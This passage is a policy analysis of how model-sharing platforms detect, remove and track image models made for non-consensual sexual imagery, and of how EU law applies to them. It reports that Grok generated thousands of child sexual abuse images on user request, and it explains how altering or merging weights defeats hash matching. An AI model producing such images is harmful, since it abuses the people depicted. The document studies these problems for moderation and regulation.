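In a University of Bristol project, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach to the same problem. In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, they propose combining four kinds of evidence about a suspicious model, including its weights, its internal representations and the path it takes from noise towards a picture. They call the framework promising but leave controlled experiments to future work, so there are no error rates to compare with the other methods. ESGI, in its project brief of the same title,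 limited the work to harmless subjects such as food and vehicles, and warned that many models can make inappropriate pictures without being trained to.

Weight inspection can suggest what an adapter's maker trained it to draw, which is the hardest thing to learn from a bland page. It works less well on merged models, which Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude from their claims. The user who merged the actress adapter into Kestrel left no separate adapter file to inspect. A platform that knew the merged model came from Kestrel could subtract Kestrel's weights, but the result would mix the adapter with all the other changes. All these methods are for image models, so they don't help find uncensored language models.

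### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many models when most models are permitted. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 3 million models, of which 15,000 (0.5%) are prohibited. Its detector catches 95% of the prohibited models and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 14,250 prohibited models and 59,700 permitted ones, so only about one flag in five is correct. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take moderators about 12,300 hours.

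That is a year's work for around seven or eight people, which a large platform can afford. New uploads would take less work. If 5,000 models arrive each day, the detector flags about 123 of them, which three moderators could review. False alarms are a bigger problem if the platform lets the detector delete models without review, because it would then remove four permitted models for every prohibited one.

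Screening fewer models saves work, but the effect on accuracy depends on which models the platform picks. It could screen only models that make images. Suppose there are 300,000 of these, including 12,000 of the site's 15,000 prohibited models, so 4% of them are prohibited. The platform could instead screen only the most downloaded 1.5% of models, which account for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face. Suppose 0.5% of those are prohibited, the same share as on the whole site.

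| Models screened | Number | Prohibited | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000,000 | 15,000 | 14,250 | 59,700 | 19% | 12,300 hours |
| Image models | 300,000 | 12,000 | 11,400 | 5,760 | 66% | 2,900 hours |
| Most downloaded | 45,000 | 225 | 214 | 896 | 19% | 185 hours |

Screening only image models makes the flags much more reliable, because prohibited models are more common among them. The platform still finds three-quarters of all prohibited models with less than a quarter of the work. Screening only the most downloaded models takes very little time, but the flags are no more reliable than when the platform screens every model, and it never screens 14,775 of the prohibited ones.

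A second detector would also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms from 59,700 to about 1,200 and still catch 13,500 prohibited models. Real detectors probably share some mistakes. But Africa and colleagues found that combining their method with Gaussian probing identified subjects slightly better than either method alone, so the two don't make all the same errors.

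The ten-minute review is optimistic because it assumes that the moderator has something to look at. When an adapter's page is empty and the law forbids generating the picture that would show whether the adapter is prohibited, more time won't help. The platform then has to decide whether to refuse the file on a detector's score alone or ask the uploader to explain what the adapter does.

### Monitoring hosted apps in use

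A platform can't see what people do with a model they've downloaded, but requests to an app it hosts, and the resulting pictures, normally pass through the platform's servers. The platform can therefore check each request before the app acts on it and each picture before the user sees it.

Platforms can't rely on model developers' own filters. Only 45 of the 1,141 full-size prohibited models that Wang and colleagues found included the standard safety filter for image models, and eight of those models' pages explained how to turn it off. A filter run by the platform would be harder to remove. According to Senator Hassan's letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, Hugging Face has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and says it is working on it.

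Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small model, already available on the site, that reads an editing request and estimates the risk that it would sexualise someone. Such apps could add it as a filter at almost no cost. Grok, an AI model, wrote most of the filter's examples of abusive requests after other large models had refused to write any.

The filter classified about 99% of 971 test requests correctly. But only 70 of them were risky, so a filter that approved everything would have been right 93% of the time. The tested filter's F1 score of 0.92, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is a better measure, though the test requests were similar to those used in training. The filter works mainly in English, while AI Forensics received requests in 33 languages. It also doesn't examine the photograph, so it can't determine whether "remove the jacket"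 would leave a woman in a shirt or naked. Checking the finished picture would catch many such cases.

False alarms matter much less here than in a search through millions of models. About three in five requests to AI Forensics' apps were attempts to sexualise someone in a photograph. A filter with the error rates from the invented example would correctly block 570 out of 1,000 requests to these apps and wrongly block eight. A wrongly blocked user can reword the request, whereas an uploader whose model is wrongly deleted may lose months of work.

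Monitoring reduces privacy, because the platform has to process photographs and requests that users may consider private. The platform can limit this intrusion by checking them automatically and keeping only a count of blocked requests for each app. A sudden rise in that count would also alert moderators to an app whose owner changed its code after it passed the platform's test.

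## Removing a model and its copies

Before a platform removes a model, somebody has to establish that it breaks a rule, and the uploader should get a chance to object. Deleting the model's page then takes seconds, but the platform still has to deal with copies, some of them on sites it does not control.

### From report to appeal

Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report models. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user opens a menu on the model's page, picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. This works well for reporting a broken file but badly for a woman who has found an adapter that depicts her, because every visitor can learn from her report whom the model depicts, and anyone who wants a copy will know to take one quickly. She can email the company's safety team instead, but private reporting ought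 to be the default for models of real people.

A moderator then reviews the report. If the model depicts a private person, the platform can block downloads during the review, since a mistaken block would affect the uploader for only a few days. Blocking a popular general model would break programs that thousands of people use, so the platform should finish the review before blocking one.

Hugging Face's staff can do more than delete a model. Under the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, they can also ask the uploader for changes, lower the model's ranking, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, restrict interactions, disable access or close the account. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for resolving a complaint.

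Copyright complaints follow a more definite procedure. Staff check the notice, disable the file and inform the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. If the counter-notice meets the legal requirements, the file can return unless the person who complained goes to court within 14 US business days, according to ConductAtlas. To contest any other removal, the uploader emails the company with arguments and evidence. Users in the European Union can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. EU law also obliges platforms to act on notices of illegal content.

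GitHub also accepts appeals against decisions not to act, so a victim can challenge a moderator's rejection of their report. If only uploaders could appeal, the system could correct wrongful removals but not wrongly rejected reports.

A useful notice to the uploader would name the file, the rule and the evidence, and state whether a person or a detector made the decision. The platform should also keep a locked copy of the file until the appeal deadline passes, so that it can restore the file after a successful appeal even if no other copy exists.

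### What happens to derivatives and apps

The reason for removing a model should determine what happens to its derivatives. If someone trained a model on child sexual abuse material, that material influenced the weights of every derivative, so the platform should remove them all. If a platform removed an image model because its uploader advertised it for undressing people, it may be reasonable to keep a version that someone has retrained to draw floor plans. Compressed copies do nearly the same thing as the original, so the platform can remove them without a new review. Merged models need a review because, for example, a model made to imitate an actress may no longer produce a recognisable likeness of her after it is merged with another.

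A hosted app with its own copy of the model will keep running after the deletion until the platform finds it and switches it off. Outside the platform, Wang and colleagues' *Monet* study found 1,102 GitHub projects that used 216 of the prohibited image models. Only six of those projects stored model files, so deleting the original would break new installations of most of the others until someone changed the link. The study also found that Runware, a company that runs models for other firms' software, offered 3,928 of the prohibited models. Its customers can use these models without downloading anything, and deleting a model from Civitai does not by itself remove it from Runware.

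### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's early ban on sexual pictures of real people applied only on the site itself. People downloaded adapters for real people and for specific sex acts, then combined them at home to make such pictures. Maiberg (2025) describes this practice in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, drawing on his time in online groups that shared the images.

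Civitai also let users post "bounties", paid requests that others competed to fulfil. Users paid in the site's currency, which cost a dollar per 1,000 units. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They confirmed that 323, or about 7%, were for depictions of a real person, most often a female celebrity. Of these, 24 came with example pictures that Civitai had rated as adult. That number is probably too low, because the language model used to find real people in the adult requests would not process explicit pictures and relied on the text.

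Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content in April 2025, stopped people from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card payment processor, which cut the site off in May.

On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the platform would remove all models and images of real people, including harmless pictures and those of private individuals. This covered fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai gave new laws in the United States and Europe as one reason, but it also wrote that the change was required to continue talks with "specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. It said it might readmit such models once there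 was a way to verify consent.

Civitai closed public access to the models first and let uploaders retrieve their own files for a short time. Volunteers had begun saving the site's models when the payment trouble started, but they had less time than they expected, and many models disappeared before they could copy them. One volunteer told the group that there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". A prolific maker of non-consensual images complained on Telegram that the removal affected him. Advance notice is normally fair to uploaders, but other users also learn from a public warning which models to copy. Closing public access first partly avoided this problem.

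In July, 404 Media found that the volunteers had copied more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress would not find them. The volunteers had built a separate website where anyone could enter a model's old name, old link or hash (a code computed from the file) and get sample pictures and a link to the copy. They also used Hugging Face to share a program that uploaded Civitai's models in batches.

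404 Media's reporter found the copies using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, who had counted at least 50,000 deletions. About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. More copies may have survived on private drives or other sites.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer reported that the models were still up more than a week later. By 24 July the company had removed only some of the models that Transformer had reported, and a brief search of the main uploaders' accounts turned up many similar ones. Hugging Face could have asked for the list that the reporter used. A year later, Bouchaud and Semenzin found that a simple search for apps tagged "not safe for work" still returned tools for digitally undressing people, running on Hugging Face's own machines.

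404 Media (2025) reported that other uploaders moved to Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai. That July, Tensor.Art announced a "temporary" restriction on pornographic models and models of celebrities, again because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies can reach several platforms at once, which no platform's own moderators can do. But they also pushed Civitai into removing harmless fan art, and uploaders have no obvious way to appeal to them.

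### CivArchive and the Monet study

CivArchive is a website that preserves access to models removed from Civitai and elsewhere. It mostly stores descriptions and links to files hosted on other sites. It publishes no content policy or procedure for requesting removal.

In their September 2026 paper *Monet*, Wang and colleagues used a keyword search and an AI classifier to pick out 23,947 image models dating from October 2022 to May 2026. Almost four-fifths were on Civitai or CivArchive. The researchers counted versions and copies separately.

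| Site | Prohibited or restricted models found |
|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 |
| CivArchive | 8,318 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 |
| Shakker | 1,015 |
| SeaArt | 806 |
| TensorArt | 781 |
| Hugging Face | 621 |
| ModelScope | 20 |

Only 935 of these models advertised a real person's likeness, so the study is mainly about sexual content and copyrighted characters and covers a small part of what Civitai deleted in May 2025.

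The researchers found 997 models still available on CivArchive after Civitai had removed them. These made up 12% of the models they found on CivArchive and about 4% of all the models in the study. Neither figure shows what share of removed models remain available as copies, because nobody counted the removed models that left no copy.

*Monet* also reports that platforms had copied 41% of the models from other platforms. Most of these are on CivArchive, where every model is a copy or a link by design. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of 15,629 models (about 9%) carried a label showing that the site had copied them.

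The researchers describe a sudden migration to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules and a month before it banned content depicting real people. CivArchive's records show a huge number of new entries on that date, but the site collects models in bulk, so the spike could be one large import by the archive itself rather than thousands of developers deciding to move. Civitai received almost as many new prohibited models in May (446) as in April (451).

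CivArchive depends on Hugging Face, where it linked to files for 2,099 of its prohibited models. These files were in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Two repositories held the same 9,982 files, just under Hugging Face's limit of 10,000 files per folder. Far more of CivArchive's download links, covering 5,680 models, led to Civitai, but those links stop working when Civitai deletes the file. Hugging Face could disable much of the archive by reviewing the 424 accounts, although many of their files may be harmless.

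Some developers make money from prohibited models. Wang and colleagues collected 1,393 outside links from the models' pages, and 43% of the links led to sites that take payments or subscriptions, such as Patreon. One developer gave away a light version of a model on Civitai and sold the full one. Another sold adapters, pictures and custom training on a site that recorded more than 3,000 payments.

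The largest operation involved 668 models on three sites, and nearly all the models linked to the same two documents. One was a form with prices for 649 characters and art styles that customers could order as adapters, and the other listed 914 completed commissions. A smaller group of 40 models, some pornographic, advertised a service for mass-producing social media accounts. The study gives no total income. The links are useful to a platform for tracing an uploader who changes accounts and file names, because that uploader usually wants customers to find the same shop.

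Wang and colleagues propose that platforms share identifiers or hashes of models that break their rules, track where the copies go, and tell one another when they remove something. After Civitai's ban, such a system could have given Hugging Face a list of 50,000 hashes to check against its files.

### Exact copies and altered ones

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, which Civitai uses, produces a 64-character hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files practically never share one. Renaming an adapter "Test model" does not change its hash. A platform can compute the hash when a file arrives and look it up in a list almost instantly, without opening the file or knowing what it depicts.

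Changing a single bit of a model file changes its hash. In the earlier example, a hobbyist made an adapter of an actress for the image model Kestrel. If he deletes one word from the training notes stored in the adapter file, the hash changes completely, although the adapter still produces exactly the same pictures. The platform can avoid this by hashing only the weights, but if he adds a millionth to one weight, that hash changes too. Compressing the adapter or merging it into Kestrel changes nearly all the numbers in the file. A hash list therefore stops people who copy files in bulk without altering them, as many archivists do, but not anyone who makes a small effort to change them.

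Fingerprinting detects copies by similarity instead of identity. One method compares two models' weights position by position and computes their correlation, which is 1 for identical weights and 0 for no relation. For tables of 4,096 by 4,096 weights from two unrelated models, the correlation would typically differ from 0 by only about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. A lightly fine-tuned or compressed copy usually has a correlation close to 1 with its parent, so such copies are easy to distinguish from unrelated models.

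This identifies Kestrel's descendants, but most of them are harmless. To find the actress, the platform has to look for the deleted adapter inside the merged model. That model's weights are 60% of Kestrel with the adapter's correction BA, plus 40% of someone else's fine-tuned Kestrel, whose changes can be called D:

0.6(W + BA) + 0.4(W + D) = W + 0.6BA + 0.4D

The platform subtracts Kestrel's weights W and compares the remainder with BA. If BA and D are equally large and unrelated, the remainder's correlation with BA is 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.83. Compressing the merged model to 4 bits adds rounding errors. Even if these errors were ten times as large as the remainder, the correlation would be about 0.08, still hundreds of times the correlation expected by chance.

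These are calculations for an ideal case, not measured error rates. The platform must know the parent model and have kept the adapter or a summary of it. An uploader can also reorder a model's internal units without changing how the model works. The copy then no longer matches position by position, so the platform needs a comparison that ignores the order of the units. A new adapter trained on the same photographs is not a copy and may not match.

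Other methods compare what models produce. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of language models the same prompts and checked whether their answers agreed more often than those of unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs the method identified as related were in fact related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. It works without access to the weights, so an investigator could use it to test the model behind an app. But the models had at most 4 billion weights, and the results provide little evidence about image adapters.

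Ancestry records require far fewer resources, and some sites that copy models already publish these records. SeaArt named Civitai as the source of 749 of the prohibited models in *Monet*, and TensorArt did so for 297. If Civitai deletes one of those models and notifies the other site, that site can find its copy even if the file has changed. LiblibAI labelled 387 models as copies without recording where they came from, so it could not match a message from Civitai to them.

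Such records are often incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that almost a third of popular text models that have a parent do not declare it. If parents were omitted at that rate independently at each step, only about 30% of three-step chains would be complete. A platform could use fingerprints to fill the gaps, and ask the uploader to confirm a suspected parent before acting on it.

### Whether removal helps when copies remain

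Maiberg expected Civitai's ban to hamper people who make non-consensual images, but not for long, since uploaders could move to other sites. The copies on Hugging Face and CivArchive partly support his prediction. But a deletion can still prevent harm by making the model harder to find and use, so it should not be judged by whether a copy survives somewhere.

Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues, and many of them could come across an adapter of an actress while browsing. After the ban, they had to know that an archive existed, find it, and follow a link to a file with a meaningless name. This is easy for members of the archiving group, as it was for Transformer's journalists. It is a bigger obstacle for someone with only a passing idea of making such a picture, and earlier sections gave reasons to think that such people account for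 much of the harm.

The available download counts don't establish how big the obstacle is. *Monet* gives an average of 23,023 downloads for models on CivArchive and 1,549 for models on Civitai. This gap doesn't establish that the archive is more popular, because CivArchive mostly links to files elsewhere and its figures probably include activity on the original sites. None of these sources compares how many people obtained the same models, or how many abusive pictures they made, before and after the ban.

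The benefit of removal also depends on what the platform removes. Deleting an app stops people from using it, unless the owner hosts it elsewhere. An adapter that generates images of a schoolgirl may have only a handful of downloads, so there is a good chance that the platform can delete it before anyone reposts it. An adapter for a film star will probably survive in an archive, though fewer people will find it. Deletion helps least against an uncensored language model that criminals want, because they need only one other copy and have the patience to look for it.

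Removal is therefore worth doing, and doing quickly, even when it is incomplete. The evidence for this is that archivists failed to save many of the models, a few users complained, and removal adds obvious extra steps. This evidence does not include a measured fall in abuse.

### Mistakes on shared lists

A shared list spreads wrong decisions as easily as correct ones. One uploader had warned users not to use his model for political manipulation, and the classifier in *Monet* misclassified the warning as an advertisement for that use. It also misclassified a copyright disclaimer as evidence of infringement. If a list of 10,000 models had the classifier's error rate of about 12%, about 1,200 entries would be wrong, and every platform that automatically deleted the listed models would repeat all of those errors.

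Platforms also have different rules, for example on sexualised poses, so a model that belongs on one platform's list can be acceptable on another platform.

Political satire is at particular risk. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face removed singing models of Xi Jinping but not of Joe Biden. If platforms had automatically shared removal decisions, one complaint about the Xi models could have removed them from every participating platform. The uploader would then have had to appeal to each platform separately, perhaps without learning which one made the original decision.

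Platforms can limit this damage by sharing the reason for a removal along with the hash. Each entry should include the rule, the platform that applied it, the kind of evidence and whether a person checked it. A platform that receives entries can then ignore those based on rules it does not have and review the rest itself. Automatic blocking makes sense for exact copies of models that trained specialists have confirmed were made for child sexual abuse material. For everything else, a match should only send the model to a moderator. When an uploader wins an appeal, the platform that shared the entry should send the correction to every platform that received it, and those platforms should restore any copies they removed because of the entry.

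## What European Union law requires of platforms and uploaders

Two European Union laws matter most for harmful models. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what a platform must do about illegal material that its users upload. The AI Act regulates the people and companies that supply AI, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned certain systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both laws also apply to non-European companies. The AI Act, for example, covers suppliers to the EU market wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A model file fits awkwardly into both laws because lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly with posts, pictures and goods for sale in mind, and most of the AI Act deals with finished products.

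### Illegal content and the platform's immunity

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or "in relation to an activity". Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)* explains that other laws determine what is illegal. The same upload can therefore be illegal in one member state and lawful in another. Hugging Face (2023) raised this problem in its comments on the DSA's reporting rules and asked regulators not to make platforms decide whether something is technically illegal.

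The words "in relation to an activity" make a web page that offers counterfeit handbags illegal content, even if its text and pictures are harmless, because the sale is illegal. A file of weights could likewise be illegal content because the law forbids offering it, even though nothing in the numbers looks unlawful.

A platform is not liable for what its users store as long as it doesn't know that the material is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps this immunity only if it removes or blocks the material quickly. If it loses its immunity, a victim or prosecutor still needs another law that makes it liable.

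The platform's knowledge must concern particular content. AI Forensics, for example, shared its findings on undressing apps with Hugging Face before publishing them in July. That general warning does not give Hugging Face knowledge, in the legal sense, of each app it hosts. A notice that identifies one app can give it knowledge of that app, if a careful moderator could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

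Every host must offer an electronic way to report illegal content. The sender explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact web address, and normally adds a name and email address, though reports of child sexual abuse can be anonymous. The host must decide promptly and tell the sender the result. If the host removes a model, makes it harder to find or closes an account, it must also tell the uploader which law or rule it applied, which facts it relied on, whether software was involved and how to object.

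Most platforms must give uploaders and people who sent notices at least six months to complain about a decision, and they can't use software alone to decide those complaints. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from the complaint rules, though they still have to handle notices and give reasons for their decisions. A small site for image adapters could therefore lawfully offer no appeals.

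The DSA doesn't set a fixed deadline for removal. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises this and points out that newer American and British rules give platforms 48 hours to remove non-consensual intimate imagery.

EU law bars governments from requiring a platform to monitor everything its users store. A platform can choose to scan uploads without losing its immunity from liability. The law is less clear on whether a detector's flag counts as knowledge of illegal content before a moderator has reviewed it, which matters if most flags are wrong.

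In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court may order a host to search for and remove identical copies of material already found illegal, and equivalent material if the host doesn't have to assess it independently. A list of hashes would work well for such an order, but finding the same adapter inside a merged model would probably require too much judgement.

### Whether the EU has acted against Hugging Face

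The largest platforms have further duties under what Peers (2026) calls a special regulatory regime. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). These platforms must assess the risks their design creates, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, and take steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check their work. The European Commission supervises the platforms directly and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

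These duties would suit a model-sharing platform better than notices do, because the Commission could ask why popular image apps have no filters without waiting for somebody to report each app.

But Hugging Face does not appear to have these duties. It was not among the 25 services with this status on the European Commission's list of 24 July 2026. On 31 August the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the total to 28 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026), so the Commission is willing to apply the DSA to AI services. There is no sign that it has since designated Hugging Face.

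Hugging Face's 18 million users worldwide are well below the threshold, but the platform may still reach it because the DSA also counts people who visit without an account. LinkedIn, for example, reported 45.2 million logged-in users in the EU and 132.5 million logged-out visits.

In July, after the AI Forensics report, the Commission said it was examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). The Commission pointed to the DSA and to parts of the AI Act that would apply from 2 August. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the matter to the Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service that receives reports of illegal online content.

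The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings against Hugging Face since then. It is unclear what Pharos and Arcom did with the referral. Arcom may have a larger role than the Commission, because each member state supervises the smaller platforms established there and Hugging Face has a company in Paris. Arcom could examine how Hugging Face handles notices and complaints, but it could not impose the duties reserved for the largest platforms.

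Designating a platform would not guarantee that it prevents harm either. The Commission had designated X more than two years before users began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more regulation or better enforcement of its existing rules.

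A different weakness, according to Shultz and colleagues, is that most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked one in six of the women to sexual deepfakes. That figure includes search results and pages that only advertised a tool beside a politician's biography. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online.

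### The bans that began in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act. Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not consented, and Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. Both bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the bans applied only from 2 December.

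For suppliers of AI systems ("providers" in the AI Act), Article 5(1a) limits the bans to two situations (wording reproduced in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). In one, a system is illegal because its intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. An app that advertises that it can undress people falls under this rule, and a warning not to misuse it would hardly change its purpose.

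A system with an innocent purpose can also be illegal. A regulator would have to establish that:

- the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works;
- users can obtain it without significant technical modification; and
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

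The regulation's recitals, the introductory explanations that courts use to interpret EU law, give examples of safeguards. They include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and accepting reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden results or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

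The AI Forensics test suggests that popular image editors can produce such results without modification, but AI Forensics sent each model only one request, which doesn't establish that the results are reproducible. A regulator could repeat the request with different photographs, then check whether the app has safeguards. The prototype that AI Forensics built in August could automate much of this work.

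The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people that show intimate parts or sexually explicit acts. It does not cover cartoonish pictures or changes to the background of an existing nude photograph. It also does not cover a picture that puts a classmate in a bikini but reveals nothing more, even if its maker wants to humiliate her. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that critics may find the wording too narrow to cover all the harms.

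The ban also allows for consent, so an adult performer could license a model that makes explicit pictures of her. The model's provider would need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate her consent. Civitai said it lacked such a method when it removed its models of real people.

The bans apply to users only when they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. Users don't break the bans if they produce it by accident or use a poorly protected editor to make lawful pictures. The AI Act also exempts individuals from its user obligations for purely personal, non-professional use. A student who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo may therefore escape the ban on use, though a regulator could argue that abusing another person is not purely personal.

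Criminal law may apply instead. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who create sexual deepfakes and make them available to the public. That offence concerns the finished picture, so it doesn't directly cover someone who shares a model. It may also not cover a student who keeps the picture to himself.

Testers have some protection under the ban on child sexual abuse material. The recitals accept legitimate testing of whether a system complies, but only where national law provides a defence. A platform that wants to run such tests must therefore check the criminal law of each country involved.

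Breaking either ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. A two-person company with a turnover of €500,000 could be fined at most €35,000.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The AI Office mainly handles systems made by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into the largest platforms. A national authority normally handles an app that a hobbyist builds on someone else's model. Collecting a fine from an anonymous hobbyist outside the EU is likely to be hard, so asking the platform to switch off the app will often be more practical.

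### When a model file counts as an AI system

The bans apply to "AI systems", which the AI Act distinguishes from models. According to recital 97 of the original Act, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On this reading, the bans don't cover a file that contains only weights. An adapter is even further from being a system, because it does nothing without another model's weights.

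The bans can also be read more broadly. Article 5(1a) refers to a system's training and architecture, and the recitals list two safeguards that developers build into the weights: cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The recitals also mention open-source releases when discussing how a provider should respond to misuse. Lawmakers clearly expected the bans to cover some models that people can download.

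Both readings could be right, depending on the upload. Weights published with a program, installation instructions and a page where users type requests look like a system, while a weights file on its own looks like a component. Many uploads fall in between, such as an adapter whose page names the exact base model and program needed to run it.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the argument that a ban on undressing apps misses the point because the tools are available on Hugging Face without being apps. This worry is fair for weights and adapters but less convincing for the hosted apps that AI Forensics examined, since these are ready to use and the law does not depend on whether anyone calls them apps. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the EU's rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they don't think the present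 wording clearly does.

On 2 December the Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, and it will accept comments until 8 January 2027. Even the final guidelines are unlikely to settle disputes over the bans. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states that the existing guidelines on other AI Act bans are non-binding and that the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law.

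Hobbyists may have another defence. Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Someone who shares an adapter for fun can argue that this is not commercial activity. That argument would be much harder to make for the uploaders in the *Monet* study who linked their models to shops and paid subscriptions.

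It is also unclear whether a platform places its users' systems on the market. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark. A platform that only stores an upload doesn't fit this definition well. In one example in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission treated a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider.

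It is less clear who counts as the provider of a hosted app. Hugging Face supplies the web address, the computers and sometimes free processing, and its name is on every page. But the uploader writes the app, chooses the model and can add a filter, so the uploader looks more like the provider. The AI Act leaves the DSA's immunity for hosts in place.

The Commission's first steps under the new bans are consistent with treating platforms as intermediaries. It used the DSA to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services. It asked how they assess the risks and stop users from downloading illegal apps. These requests don't settle Hugging Face's legal position, because an app store delivers apps to the user's phone, whereas Hugging Face also runs many of the apps.

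In June 2026 the European Parliament and the member states also provisionally agreed to revise the EU's criminal law on child sexual abuse. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), the new rules address AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce child sexual abuse material. The word "adapted" seems to fit fine-tuned models, though the rule again refers to systems rather than models. The agreement still needs formal adoption, after which member states must write it into their own laws.

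### General-purpose models and the people who modify them

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and these apply to the model itself, whether or not anyone has turned it into a system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a rough test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, or pictures or video from text. These developers must do four things:

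1. Keep technical documentation for regulators.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the material used for training.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, alter and share the model freely, and the developer may not charge for it. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, which could give platforms better information about where models come from than many model cards do.

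This complicates licences that try to prevent abuse. The 2025 guidelines allow proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights, but a ban on commercial use disqualifies a model. Kestrel's licence, which forbids sexual images of real people, would probably qualify. A licence with a long list of forbidden uses might not, and its developer would then have to produce more documents than one who permits everything.

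The open-source exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this category. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, though protection against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights. An open-source licence also does not exempt an AI system from the bans on sexual material.

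Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. Under the guidelines, this normally happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

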